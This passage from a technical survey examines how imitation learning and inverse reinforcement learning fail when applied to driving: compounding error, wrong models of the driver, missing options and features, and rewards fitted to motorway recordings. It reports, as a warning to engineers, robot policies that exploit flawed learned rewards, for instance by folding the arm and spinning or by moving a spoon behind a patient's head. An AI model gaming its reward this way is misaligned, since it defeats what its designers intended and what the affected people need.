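In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a learner gains by seeing the consequences of its own actions. They define a moment as the expected value of a function of states and actions; Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations are examples. As with feature expectations, a policy that matches the human's moments for every function in a set performs as well as the human if that set contains the true reward.

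They treat learning as a game in which one player chooses a policy and the other looks for the function that best separates the policy's behaviour from the human's. If the policy player reduces the average difference per step to ε, the worst-case loss depends on what the learner compares. In the table below, Q-values are the total rewards expected after an action, and H plays the same role as u.

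| What the learner compares | What it needs | Loss grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards collected on its own drives and the human's | Recordings, plus a simulator or a real road | εT |
| Q-values of actions in states the human visited | Recordings only | εT² |
| Q-values of actions in states the policy visits | A simulator or road, and a human to query | εHT |

Behaviour cloning belongs in the second row and DAgger in the third. GAIL, the adversarial method related to AIRL, solves a game like the one in the first row.

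On a road beside a cliff, suppose a policy drives off at the first of 100 decisions with probability 0.1 and copies the human perfectly at the other 99. Its average error in the states the human visits is only 0.001, but if each step at the bottom of the cliff adds a loss of 1, its expected loss is about 10. A learner that compares whole drives also counts the steps at the bottom, so it measures a difference of about 0.1 per step. To reduce that difference to 0.001, its policy could drive off only once in a thousand drives, for an expected loss of about 0.1.

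That makes the linear bound look better than it is, because an ε of 0.001 is much harder to reach in the first row. Swamy and colleagues prove that where mistakes are irreversible, an error rate of κ in a single state can lead to a loss on the order of κT². Ignoring constants, keeping the loss to 0.1 over 100 steps would then require an error rate of one in 100,000. The search can also be much harder, because five actions at each of 100 steps give about 10⁷⁰ possible sequences, whereas choosing an action separately at each recorded step means considering only 500 options.

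The linear bound in the first row applies to a policy that has driven in the simulator or on the road and matched the human's totals there. It does not apply to a trajectory scorer that a company has fitted to recordings without ever running it in closed loop, even if the company calls the scorer a reward. The bound also does not apply if the set of functions leaves out something the human cared about, such as traffic approaching from behind.

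The car may also lack information that human drivers act on. A human may slow down because another driver has looked over their shoulder, a cue that the car's sensors missed. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) points out that if the functions in the matching game depend on information the learner doesn't observe, the learner cannot evaluate them and so cannot solve the game directly.

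### Demonstrations from a different car or road

The people in the recordings may have driven another vehicle or had better grip. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, bounded the resulting loss for maximum causal entropy IRL. For each state and action, they add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities. The largest such sum is d. Compared with learning from demonstrations under the car's own dynamics, the loss is at most

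γ × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

where Rmax is the largest absolute reward in any state.

In the earlier braking example, a near miss had probability 0.1 on a dry road and 0.4 on a wet one, so d is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 5,940 Rmax. But a discounted total always lies between −100 Rmax and 100 Rmax, so the values of two policies can't differ by more than 200 Rmax. At this discount factor, the bound is informative only if d is below about 0.02. With two possible outcomes, each probability would have to be accurate to within about one percentage point, and few engineers could claim to know other drivers' reactions that accurately.

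Viano and colleagues describe the bound as tight, but the loss in their example is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 here. In driving terms, suppose people on an icy road always choose the correct action but still skid 10% of the time. The automated car drives on a dry road, where the correct action never leads to a skid. A method that matches how often people were in each state will make the car choose the wrong action 10% of the time to reproduce the skids, as if people had preferred to skid. This can happen even with a reward that depends only on the state, a form that researchers often choose because it should transfer better.

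One remedy is to train against an opponent that sometimes takes control and makes the worst available move. In small grid worlds, this method held up better than the standard one as the mismatch grew, but did slightly worse in some cases where the mismatch was small. Setting the opponent's strength needs a rough estimate of the mismatch, so using the method still requires studying the road.

### When the recordings already contain recoveries

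People make small mistakes while being recorded and then correct them. Spencer and colleagues ask how far such corrections can replace a human who answers questions, and they distinguish three regimes.

In the easy regime, the learner can represent the human's policy exactly, and its error goes to zero with enough data. In the hard regime, it cannot represent the policy exactly, and its mistakes also lead to states that the human never visited. Quadratic growth in error is then unavoidable in the worst case without further help from the human. The Goldilocks regime is between these two: the learner is still imperfect, but the human visited every state that it reaches. If the learner visits each state at most C times as often as the human does, cloning loses at most the smaller of TCuε and T²ε.

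With u = 1 and C = 10, the bound for the ten-second drive is 1. If the policy spends 1% of its time at a gap of about 12 metres, and recorded drivers spent 0.01% of theirs there, C is at least 100 and the bound goes back up to at least 10. If no recorded driver ever came that close, C is infinite.

A simulator can help in the Goldilocks regime. The researcher runs the policy, estimates how much more often it visits each state than the human did, and weights the human's actions in that state accordingly. The few recorded recoveries at 12 metres then count for more in training, though weighting can't replace recoveries that were never recorded. This brings the growth in error back to linear, plus a term for errors in the estimated weights.

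In one driving example, a traffic light turns yellow. A human who is braking now was nearly always braking a moment ago, so a policy that receives the previous action as an input can score well by repeating it. If a driver switches pedals once every five seconds, repetition is right 98% of the time at ten decisions a second. The test error is low because the recordings always supply the human's previous action. On the road, the policy receives its own previous action instead, so once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

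Standard robotics benchmarks would not have revealed this growth in error. Spencer and colleagues used behavioral cloning on seven of them, with 25 expert demonstrations each, and came within the expert's margin of error on nearly all. They conclude that these benchmarks fall in the easy regime. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that a cloned driving policy will work when the car acts on its own plans.

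### When cloning avoids the square

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that part of the quadratic penalty comes from how researchers train and measure the policy. The argument at the start of this section turns an error per decision into a chance of leaving the human's path, and pays a factor of T to do so. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly. They train with cross-entropy, which they call log loss. Adding up log losses along a drive amounts to fitting the probability of the whole trajectory. With n demonstrations, the chance of any disagreement then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the drives are. The bound on the extra cost becomes

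8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. With a million candidates, 10,000 ten-second demonstrations, a total reward of up to 100 and 95% confidence, it comes to 1.4. For 20-second drives with twice the possible reward, it is 2.8, so the growth is linear.

The old bound remains correct for a given error per decision. The new bound holds only if the human always acts the same way in the same situation, the set of policies includes the human's, and the policy uses one set of parameters for the whole drive. If a policy has separate parameters for every time step, its total error can still grow with the square of the number of decisions. When all three conditions hold, no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on plain cloning in general.

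Drivers are harder to copy when their choices vary. If the recorded drivers, as a group, pass slower cars two times in three, the bound includes a term that grows as T/√n. A drive twice as long may then need four times as many demonstrations to keep the total extra cost constant. Foster and colleagues prove that the bound cannot be improved in general, though it can be when the variation has little effect on the outcome.

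### Why continuous steering is different

Foster's bound relies on the policy choosing exactly the same action as the human. A policy can do this when the options are "pass" and "follow", but a predicted steering angle will almost never equal the human's exactly, so a policy can be very close everywhere and still disagree at every step.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these tiny differences can grow exponentially. It constructs problems in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and any disturbance dies away exponentially both with the expert in control and with no control at all. Even so, for every learning method that returns a smooth, simple policy, there is a case where the error in execution is at least a constant times 1.05^H times the achievable training error, up to a cap, where H is now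 the number of steps. The value of 1.05^H is about 131 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

The proof uses two systems whose recordings look the same. They are like two cars that respond differently to the steering wheel, each with a driver who has adapted to it. Either driver's habits would make the other car swerve more and more. A policy that left the wheel alone would keep both cars stable, but it would not imitate either driver. A policy that copies the demonstrations closely must therefore be unstable in at least one of the cars.

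The result also applies to IRL methods that learn about the environment only from the recordings. Recovering a reward instead of copying actions does not supply the missing information about the car's dynamics. An engineer who knows the dynamics can reject every policy that would be unstable, which is probably the best theoretical argument for planning with a good vehicle model.

Like the quadratic bound, this is a worst case, and the figure of 1.05 comes from the mathematical construction, not from measurements of a car. Foster and colleagues also cloned a simulated walking robot with continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues describe ways to avoid the worst case. Simple cloning works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. More complex policies can also avoid the lower bound, for example by committing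 to several actions at a time or by using a diffusion model, which generates actions from random noise. In their simulation of a hard case, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced it further. Applying no control at all eventually did better than any of the learned policies, but a car on a motorway must be controlled.

This lower bound does not cover a trajectory scorer that jumps from one candidate to another, because such a scorer is not smooth. The scorer does choose from a finite list, which suits Foster's analysis, but the human's exact trajectory is usually not on the list. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that the error from rounding to a listed trajectory can compound exponentially.

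### Which assumptions hold in traffic

Staying in lane on an empty road comes closest to the favourable cases. Engineers can measure how the car responds to steering and braking, and a good driver can undo a small drift, so u is small. But the car is not stable by itself. At 25 metres per second, a heading error of one degree moves it sideways 0.44 metres every second. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in under two seconds. The drift continues at a steady rate, neither dying away as in Simchowitz's stable systems nor growing exponentially, so the factor of 1.05 is not an estimate for lane keeping.

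Nearly every assumption is weaker when other road users are present. Human drivers respond to cues that the car may not sense, and two drivers often act differently in what looks like the same situation. The learner then cannot represent the human exactly, so neither the easy regime nor Foster's best bound applies. Foster and colleagues give guarantees for imperfect policy classes but leave a thorough study of them to later work.

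The dynamics are also much less certain, because they now include how other drivers react when the automated car cuts in. A planner may model the car's own brakes almost perfectly and still mispredict whether the van behind will slow down. The linear bound for matching rewards holds only if the simulator models these reactions accurately.

Whether a car can recover from an error can change within seconds. A good driver 12 metres behind a slower car on a dry road can still drop back. Two seconds later, at the same closing speed, there may be no action that avoids a collision, even for a policy with a perfect reward or a perfect copy of the human. The outcome depends on how the policy behaves during those two seconds, and few recordings of careful drivers include such moments.

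## Experiments in which the true reward is known

When a reward comes from recordings of real drivers, nobody can compare it with the reward the drivers had. Asking them doesn't solve this. As Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, point out, researchers who try to establish what people value rely on assumptions about how people behave and answer questions, and those may be the very assumptions under test. To measure reward error directly, researchers write the true reward themselves:

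1. They build a simulated demonstrator that acts on the true reward, usually with a deliberate flaw.
2. They record its behaviour and run the inference algorithm on the recordings, without showing it the true reward.
3. They optimise the recovered reward and score the resulting behaviour with the true one.

Regret is how far a policy scores below a better-informed one. In the earlier braking example, if reward A is true and the algorithm returns reward B, the car brakes late in the rain and scores −3 instead of −0.5, a regret of 2.5. An experimenter can also compare the two rewards directly, but a large error in the reward does not always lead to a large regret.

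### A wrong model of the driver

In one experiment, Chan and colleagues simulated a driver trying to merge, without losing speed, into a right-hand lane where two cars were travelling more slowly. The algorithm had to infer which of four possible weights the driver put on speed. The researchers had the driver plan three, five or seven steps ahead, with each step lasting a tenth of a second.

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever their weight on speed, so their behaviour gave almost no information about that weight. The algorithm typically gave the true weight a probability of 25%, the same as guessing among the four options. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those with a high enough weight on speed overtook by going off the road, and the probability rose to about 50%. The worse driving was therefore more informative, as long as the algorithm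 was given the driver's planning horizon.

A second method estimated the weights on all the features. From the seven-step driver, it recovered weights with a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, where 1 means the weights are in the right proportions. The trajectory planned with those weights still scored 0.86, on a scale where the best trajectory scores 1 and driving straight on at constant speed scores 0. A good score on the original merge is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. The method's search also started from the true weights, an advantage that no real application has.

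Chan and colleagues then had the algorithm assume Boltzmann rationality when the demonstrator was biased. Inference became much worse, both in the merging task and in small random decision problems. It could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations, because the algorithm can assign high probability to the wrong reward. A uniform guess over the 64 possible rewards in the random problems gives the true one a probability of 1.6%, while an algorithm with the wrong model of the demonstrator might give it 0.1%. Giving the algorithm the correct type of bias helped a great deal. In many cases it did better than with the Boltzmann assumption even when the strength of the bias was wrong.

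A year later, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether reward error shrinks steadily as the model of the demonstrator improves. In their grid worlds, an agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more. It had a 30% chance of moving in a direction it hadn't chosen. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated this chance and headed for the goal when stopping at the waypoint was the better choice. An algorithm that assumes they know the correct odds will infer that the goal is worth more than it is. Other demonstrators were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint too often. For each bias, small errors in the predicted behaviour went with small errors in the inferred reward.

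Hong and colleagues also tested ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's horizontal position. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that assumes they are skilled pilots is liable to infer the wrong position. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then gave the algorithm a series of human models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The reward error fell as the models came closer to the players' behaviour.

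Their theory agrees with this under one main condition. Roughly, the likelihood of the demonstrations must fall away quickly as the reward parameters move from their best-fitting values, at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × average KL divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the assumed model

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If drivers brake late 62% of the time and the model predicts 50%, the divergence is about 0.03.

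The theory is less reassuring about a wrong discount factor. Suppose there are five actions, no reward exceeds 1 in absolute value, and the driver's discount factor is 0.98 while the algorithm assumes 0.99. Hong and colleagues' formula then gives an upper bound of 500 on the divergence, which is too loose to be useful. The reasons for optimism therefore come mainly from the experiments.

Skalse and Abate's later worst-case theorems, in which a slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward badly wrong, do not contradict those experiments. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data identify the reward, and each of their tasks had a single unknown number. A reward whose only unknown is a pad's position has no room for shaping terms, but a driving reward with dozens of weights, or a neural network, has much more room for them. Hong and colleagues also measured errors in the parameters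 rather than the resulting loss of performance, because some test environments can amplify even a small error.

### Options the driver did not have

A reward inference algorithm compares what a person did with what they could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) tested what happens when the algorithm assumes the wrong alternatives. Suppose a lorry boxes in a driver behind a slower car, so that the only possible gaps are 8 and 10 metres. The driver would prefer 40 metres but chooses 10. If an analyst hasn't noticed the lorry and assumes the options were 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres, the driver seems to have picked the shortest gap, and the algorithm infers that the driver prefers shorter gaps.

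Freedman and colleagues tested such cases on four 20 × 20 grids with lava to avoid and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person chose the best route from one set, but the algorithm assumed the person had chosen from a different set. The researchers measured regret against a planner that knew the real set, so negative regret means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Assumed options compared with the real ones | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
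|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| Extra options added | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Extra options added | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some added | No | 2.059 |

The boxed-in driver belongs in the last row, where the person's choice can be the worst option on the algorithm's list. Such a choice pushes the inferred reward towards the opposite of the truth. The median regret was zero in every row, but the largest regret in the last row was 24.7. With 24 runs per row, that single run accounts for half of the last row's mean regret of 2.059. A safety test with few scenarios could easily miss the few disastrous errors, because the typical error was harmless.

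The researchers suggest assuming too many options rather than too few when in doubt. For the boxed-in driver, once the analyst's list includes the 8-metre gap, 10 metres is no longer the worst choice. The algorithm still infers a preference for short gaps, but a weaker one.

This matters for any trajectory scorer fitted by comparing the human's trajectory with a list of generated candidates. The list is an assumption about what the driver could have done, and it may include a lane change into a space the driver couldn't see. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. On a fifth grid, they tested one plausible human bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal and so overlooked one that avoided the lava altogether. That small mismatch produced a regret of 0.666.

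### Missing and misleading features

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies rewards that predict people's judgements well but still produce bad behaviour. These rewards were learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, so they are not recovered rewards in the strict sense. However, the mathematics is close to maximum-entropy IRL in which the person chooses between two trajectories.

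In the simulated tasks, a robot arm had to reach a target, feed a patient or scratch an itch. For each task, the researchers generated 52,326 comparisons from the true reward, fitted a neural network to them and trained a policy on the learned reward. They trained a second policy on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
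|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so weak optimisation does not explain the failures. In the reaching task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45 points under that reward, while the policy that usually reached the target scored 3. The trained policy had learned to fold the arm and spin. Speed had a weak positive correlation with reward in the training data, and the learned reward extrapolated this correlation to spinning speeds far outside the range in the data.

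In the feeding task, the learned reward used the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where the two agree, so the robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. The same mistake could occur in a driving reward at a stop line. If every car in the data stops at the line or short of it, "further forward is better" fits the data as well as "closer to the line is better", but a car that maximises the first drives into the junction.

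Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, where the task needed the misleading input. Feeding success fell from 97% to 4% when the reward network could not observe a relevant input, the food on the spoon. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that input. Similarly, a driving policy might work without observing some cue but fail if its reward was fitted without it.

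Noise in the comparisons made the policies worse without reliably lowering accuracy on unseen comparisons. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse behaviour than models with 98.5%. A trajectory scorer that nearly always ranks recorded manoeuvres correctly may therefore be a poor reward for training a policy. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising the policy for straying from the training data, but the policy exploited the combined reward and performance fell further. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) treats the problem as a form of causal confusion, in which a model relies on correlations that happen to hold in its training data.

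### Demonstrators who disagree and crash

Recorded traffic mixes drivers with different priorities, but most IRL methods fit one reward to all of them. For a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, Koev (2026) tested this mismatch in a driving simulator. The car had to cross a four-way junction without traffic lights. Each second, it chose a speed of 0, 4.5 or 9 metres per second. The simulator handled the steering, and other cars reacted to the car.

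Koev trained three synthetic drivers on known rewards. One was rewarded only for its own progress, one only for its effect on others, and one for both equally. The IQ-Learn algorithm then inferred a reward from an equal mix of their drives. It estimates Q, the value of each action, and V, the value of each state, and computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
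|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 29% | 70% | 1% |
| Balanced | 25% | 54% | 21% |
| Altruistic | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| IQ-Learn on the mix | 18.0% | 23.6% | 58.4% |

The learned policy collided less often than any of its teachers, mostly because it spent half its time standing still. It was no safer once it committed to crossing. Among drives that ended before time ran out, 43% ended in a collision, compared with 40% for the three teachers combined. The policy was too hesitant to be useful, and it did not reproduce the teachers' average arrival rate of 41%.

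The teachers were not expert drivers, since each crashed in at least a quarter of its drives. The self-interested driver's reward subtracted 2 points for a collision and added 1 for arriving, and it also rewarded progress and speed. The crashes may have come from that mild penalty or from incomplete training, and the experiment does not separate the two. Either way, the synthetic drivers differ from a careful person who sometimes makes a mistake. Koev had planned to mix a minority of adversarial drives into safe ones but did not have time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much occasional bad driving a dataset can tolerate.

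As a remedy, Koev added a training term that pulls the recovered reward towards a mix of self-interest and consideration chosen by the designer. With a balanced target, the policy arrived in 46% of drives and collided in 23%. With an altruistic target, it collided in 11% but arrived in only 1%. The experiment strongly favoured this remedy because the target used the same two reward components that had produced the demonstrations. A company working with real traffic would have to write those components by hand, without knowing whether any driver shares them.

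### Drivers who avoid risk

As in the braking example, an algorithm that assumes drivers care only about the average penalty will misinterpret their caution. Suppose waiting to merge carries a penalty of 1.5 points, while merging at once carries no penalty nine times in ten and a penalty of 10 points otherwise. The average penalty for merging at once is only 1 point, but a cautious driver may still wait. The algorithm must then infer that the penalty for the bad outcome is more than 15 points, and this overestimate could distort decisions in which that outcome is much more or less likely.

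Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over the reward for each state and action. They use first-order stochastic dominance rather than a comparison of average returns, meaning that the expert should be no more likely than the learner to get a return below any given threshold. Their policy then maximises a risk measure, usually the average of the worst 5% of outcomes.

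On a 5 × 5 grid, a risk-averse agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied widely. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten demonstrations. The new method identified both goals and the high variance of the second. A Bayesian method that matches only the mean recovered the average rewards reasonably well, but it did not recover the variance and wrongly assigned a high reward to an empty corner.

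Wu and colleagues also simulated walking and running robots that occasionally incurred a large penalty for going too fast or leaning too far. In the running task, exceeding the speed limit carried a 10% chance of a 70-point penalty. The risk-averse expert scored 3,540. From ten demonstrations, the new method scored 3,469 and behaviour cloning scored 2,828. ValueDICE, an IRL-style method based only on averages, scored 1,259. Another mean-based method scored even lower, but it relied on a model of the environment trained on data from risk-neutral behaviour. The comparison partly reflects that mismatch.

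A separate test on the running robot isolates the effect of matching averages. Replacing the dominance condition with mean matching, while keeping the rest of the method, reduced the score from 1.00 to 0.22 on a scale where the worst version of the algorithm scores 0 and the best scores 1. The benefit of the dominance condition depends on knowing roughly what the expert's attitude to risk is, because the researchers chose the risk measure in advance and found that it must not be too far from the expert's own. None of their tasks involved driving, and they knew their expert's attitude because they had built the expert. Drivers' attitudes to risk would have to come from other evidence.

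### New objects at test time

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) distinguishes two ways a recovered reward can fail under new conditions. The first is reward misspecification, which is present before conditions change. If a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, for example, the robot may learn to avoid laptops when the person meant it to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. The second, which the paper calls out-of-distribution misgeneralisation, can occur even if the reward captures the right preference for the training objects. A reward fitted to scenes with a paintbrush may give modelling clay an arbitrary score because clay is a new input.

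In driving, the corresponding cases might be a reward that penalises closeness to cyclists only when they are in a cycle lane, and one that gives a horse a meaningless score. More recordings of cyclists outside cycle lanes would help with the first, but the second requires a way to recognise an unfamiliar input or relate it to a familiar one.

GIFT takes the second approach. It fits a reward by maximum-entropy IRL, and a language model compares preferred and non-preferred demonstrations to describe what the person wanted, such as "pack art supplies". When a new object appears, the language model picks a training object that plays the same role, and the robot uses the unchanged reward to score the scene as if the training object were there instead.

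Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 objects absent from training. They measured how often each reward gave the higher score to whichever of two trajectories the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next-best method by about 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the two harder ones. The alternatives matched objects by appearance or by the wording of their descriptions, so they might treat a toothbrush as a paintbrush.

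The experiment did not measure the two failures separately. Although the reward stayed fixed, the improvement may not be due only to better handling of new inputs. The inferred intention also indicates which objects matter, and that can correct a wrongly learned reward. An experimenter who knows the true reward could separate the effects by first testing the recovered reward on new arrangements of the training objects, then introducing new objects. Accuracy on pairs is also the kind of score that stayed high in Tien and colleagues' experiments while the trained policies failed.

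An agent trained with the correct reward can still fail when its environment changes. In CoinRun, a video game, researchers correctly rewarded agents for collecting a coin, but the coin was always on the right during training. Some agents learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and they kept doing so when the coin was moved. Inspecting the reward would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the policy. A car that relies only on a trained policy could fail in the same way, whereas one that plans afresh from a correct reward does not depend on a learned habit of this kind.

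### How closely the simulated demonstrators resemble drivers

Most of these demonstrators follow a formula with one adjustable flaw. A real driver can misjudge speed, overlook a gap and be in a hurry within the same few seconds, and these errors may partly cancel or reinforce each other. Hong and colleagues used human data, but they also simplified it by pooling ten players' data into a single imitation policy, which served as "the human" in their measurements.

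Several of the algorithms were also given a list of possible rewards that was certain to include the true one. Freedman and colleagues gave their algorithm the value of the goal, so it had to infer only the weights on lava and on time. Nobody can guarantee that a driving company's features include everything its drivers care about, so these experiments probably overstate how well inference would work in traffic. But some of the flaws are more extreme than any real driver's. In the merging task, the most far-sighted driver planned 0.7 seconds ahead, and the other cars never changed speed.

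Only Chan and colleagues' merging task and Koev's junction involve driving. Neither has pedestrians, poor visibility or a slippery road, so their collision rates and scores cannot serve as estimates for a real car. The inference failures are easier to transfer, because an engineer can check a particular system for them. For example, its candidate list may include manoeuvres the driver could not have made, or a feature may have the same sign throughout the recordings.

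## Rewards fitted to recorded traffic and the driving people say they want

Nobody knows the true reward of real drivers, so researchers judge a recovered reward by how well it predicts driving data they didn't use to fit it.

Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard fitted rewards to individual driving styles in 2015. Their algorithm found the single best trajectory under the current reward weights, compared its feature totals with the driver's and adjusted the weights. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scores a list of candidate trajectories instead. Huang, Wu and Lv considered a single best trajectory too strong an assumption, because people sometimes drive suboptimally or have several equally good options.

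### Fits to motorway recordings

Their recordings come from NGSIM, a public dataset that gives the position of every vehicle on a stretch of road ten times a second. They used 15 minutes of the morning rush on 640 metres of US Highway 101 and picked 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes. The reward was a weighted sum of speed, acceleration, jerk (how quickly acceleration changes), closeness to the cars ahead and behind, collisions, and the braking a manoeuvre would force on other drivers.

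For each five-second scene, the algorithm generated about 30 candidate trajectories, with up to eleven final speeds in each available lane. It assumed that drivers choose among them Boltzmann-rationally. Huang and colleagues fitted a personal reward to 35 scenes from each driver and tested it on another 15. They also fitted one general reward to 20 drivers. The error is the distance between the driver's position after five seconds and the nearest endpoint among the three most probable candidates.

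| Version | Personal reward, test error | General reward, test error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.07 m | 2.68 m |
| No term for braking forced on others | 2.20 m | 3.41 m |
| Other cars never react during fitting and testing | 2.15 m | 3.17 m |
| Full method, but other cars' movements predicted at test time | 2.32 m | 2.72 m |

A standard rule-based driver model had an error of 4.50 metres, and assuming constant velocity gave an error of 4.99 metres. However, each baseline was tested with one prediction and the rewards with three. The extra predictions reduce the error a lot, because neighbouring candidates in the same lane end 2.5 metres apart.

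The non-reacting cars made the fit slightly better on the training scenes but worse on the test scenes. If recorded cars never make room, every candidate manoeuvre that cuts in looks like a crash, and the algorithm rules out manoeuvres that a real driver might well have considered. The last row is closest to what a car on the road faces, because a real car can't know where the others will go. The personal reward lost more accuracy than the general one in that row but still did better.

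The test scenes are not fully independent of the training scenes. Each vehicle spent 50 to 70 seconds on the recorded stretch, but 50 separate five-second scenes would take 250 seconds. The scenes must therefore overlap, and a randomly chosen test scene probably shares several seconds with a training scene. The results also give no evidence of how the same person drives on another day.

### How much drivers differ

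Most of the drivers whose rewards were fitted cared about the risk in front and behind. They differed more in how they weighed speed, comfort and the effect on others. For one driver who put speed above comfort, the model gave a probability of nearly 75% to the lane change that driver made. For another who put comfort first, it gave a probability of 88% to staying in lane.

A more compact description of such differences is social value orientation, a measure from social psychology of how people trade their own benefit against that of others. Zhou, Peng and Ma (2025), in *SocialTraj*, express it as an angle α in the reward:

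R = cos α × own reward + sin α × others' reward

An angle of 0° means the driver is purely selfish, 45° means the driver's own reward and other people's count equally, and 90° means only other people's count. Zhou and colleagues inferred this angle from three seconds of movement with a Bayesian form of maximum-entropy IRL, then passed it to a diffusion model that predicted the next five seconds. On test clips from NGSIM, the best of the sampled predictions was off by 0.28 metres on average. On HighD, a set of drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German motorways, it was off by 0.24 metres.

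Those figures are for the whole predictor, which also received the automated car's planned trajectory. When Zhou and colleagues gave every driver the same orientation, 45°, instead of an individual one, the errors rose by only three or four centimetres, to 0.31 and 0.28 metres.

The angle also probably does not describe a lasting trait of the driver. In one recorded merge, the estimated angle for a slow driver, moving at 7 metres per second, rose from about 0° to about 135° and then fell to about 22° within seconds, although the method assumes that orientation stays constant over short interactions. Zhou and colleagues read the peak as strong altruism, but an angle of 135° puts a negative weight on the driver's own reward, which would mean the driver wanted to be worse off. A simpler explanation is that slow traffic held the driver up and then cleared.

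*SocialDriveGen* (2025) objects that a single angle does not distinguish a reckless driver, who has little concern for anyone's safety including their own, from a selfish one, who at least avoids crashes that would hurt them. A planner that predicts the same behavior for both could leave too little room for the reckless driver.

### Why accurate prediction is weak evidence of safety

The 100 drivers in Huang and colleagues' study drove 64 kilometres in total, while the highD dataset covers about 45,000. If people crashed once every 500,000 kilometres, we would expect 0.09 crashes in highD. Researchers therefore have to infer the crash penalty from what drivers avoided, which barely constrains its size.

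Huang and colleagues set the collision weight to −10 by hand instead of learning it, because the fixed weight predicted the drivers' behavior better than a learned one did. That may be a sensible choice, but it means the engineers chose the number that matters most for safety, and they chose it for its predictive accuracy.

Cleaning the data can remove more of the evidence of how people drove. Because the recordings were noisy, the researchers replaced each human trajectory with a smooth curve determined by its initial state and end condition. A driver who braked hard and sped up again within five seconds would appear to have driven much more gently.

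Recorded traffic often doesn't show why people drove as they did. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of how people choose routes and daily activities, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of congestion, observation errors and a lack of alternatives. Habits and information the analyst never saw cause similar problems. For example, a commuter might keep a one-second gap in a queue because other cars would cut into a longer one. Huang and colleagues' features have no term for being cut in on, so the fit would attribute the short gap to a weaker dislike of being close to other cars. A planner using that reward would then tailgate even on an otherwise empty road, where no one could cut in. The record would look the same if the driver had drifted that close while reading a text message.

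Average errors also hide rare failures. If a planner is 2 metres off in 999 scenes and 20 metres off in the one where a car ahead stops suddenly, its mean error is 2.02 metres.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) used a stricter test than Huang and colleagues did. It fitted a maximum-entropy reward to 900 recorded instants from ten pairs of people driving small vehicles next to each other, then refitted the reward ten times, each time leaving out one pair and predicting that pair's choices. The preferences carried over to new people, with the human choice ranking at 0.898 on average and no pair falling below 0.848, on a scale where 1 is the top candidate and 0.5 is chance.

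But the log-likelihood for random guessing implies about 118 candidates, so on average about a dozen scored higher than the human's actual driving. A planner that takes the top candidate would often choose differently from the human. The fitted reward also missed effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, and the researchers changed several weights before using it in their planner. They also had to sample slow driving deliberately, because the drivers were nearly always at cruising speed and a fit without slow moments would not have penalized standing still.

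### Moving a fitted reward to another place

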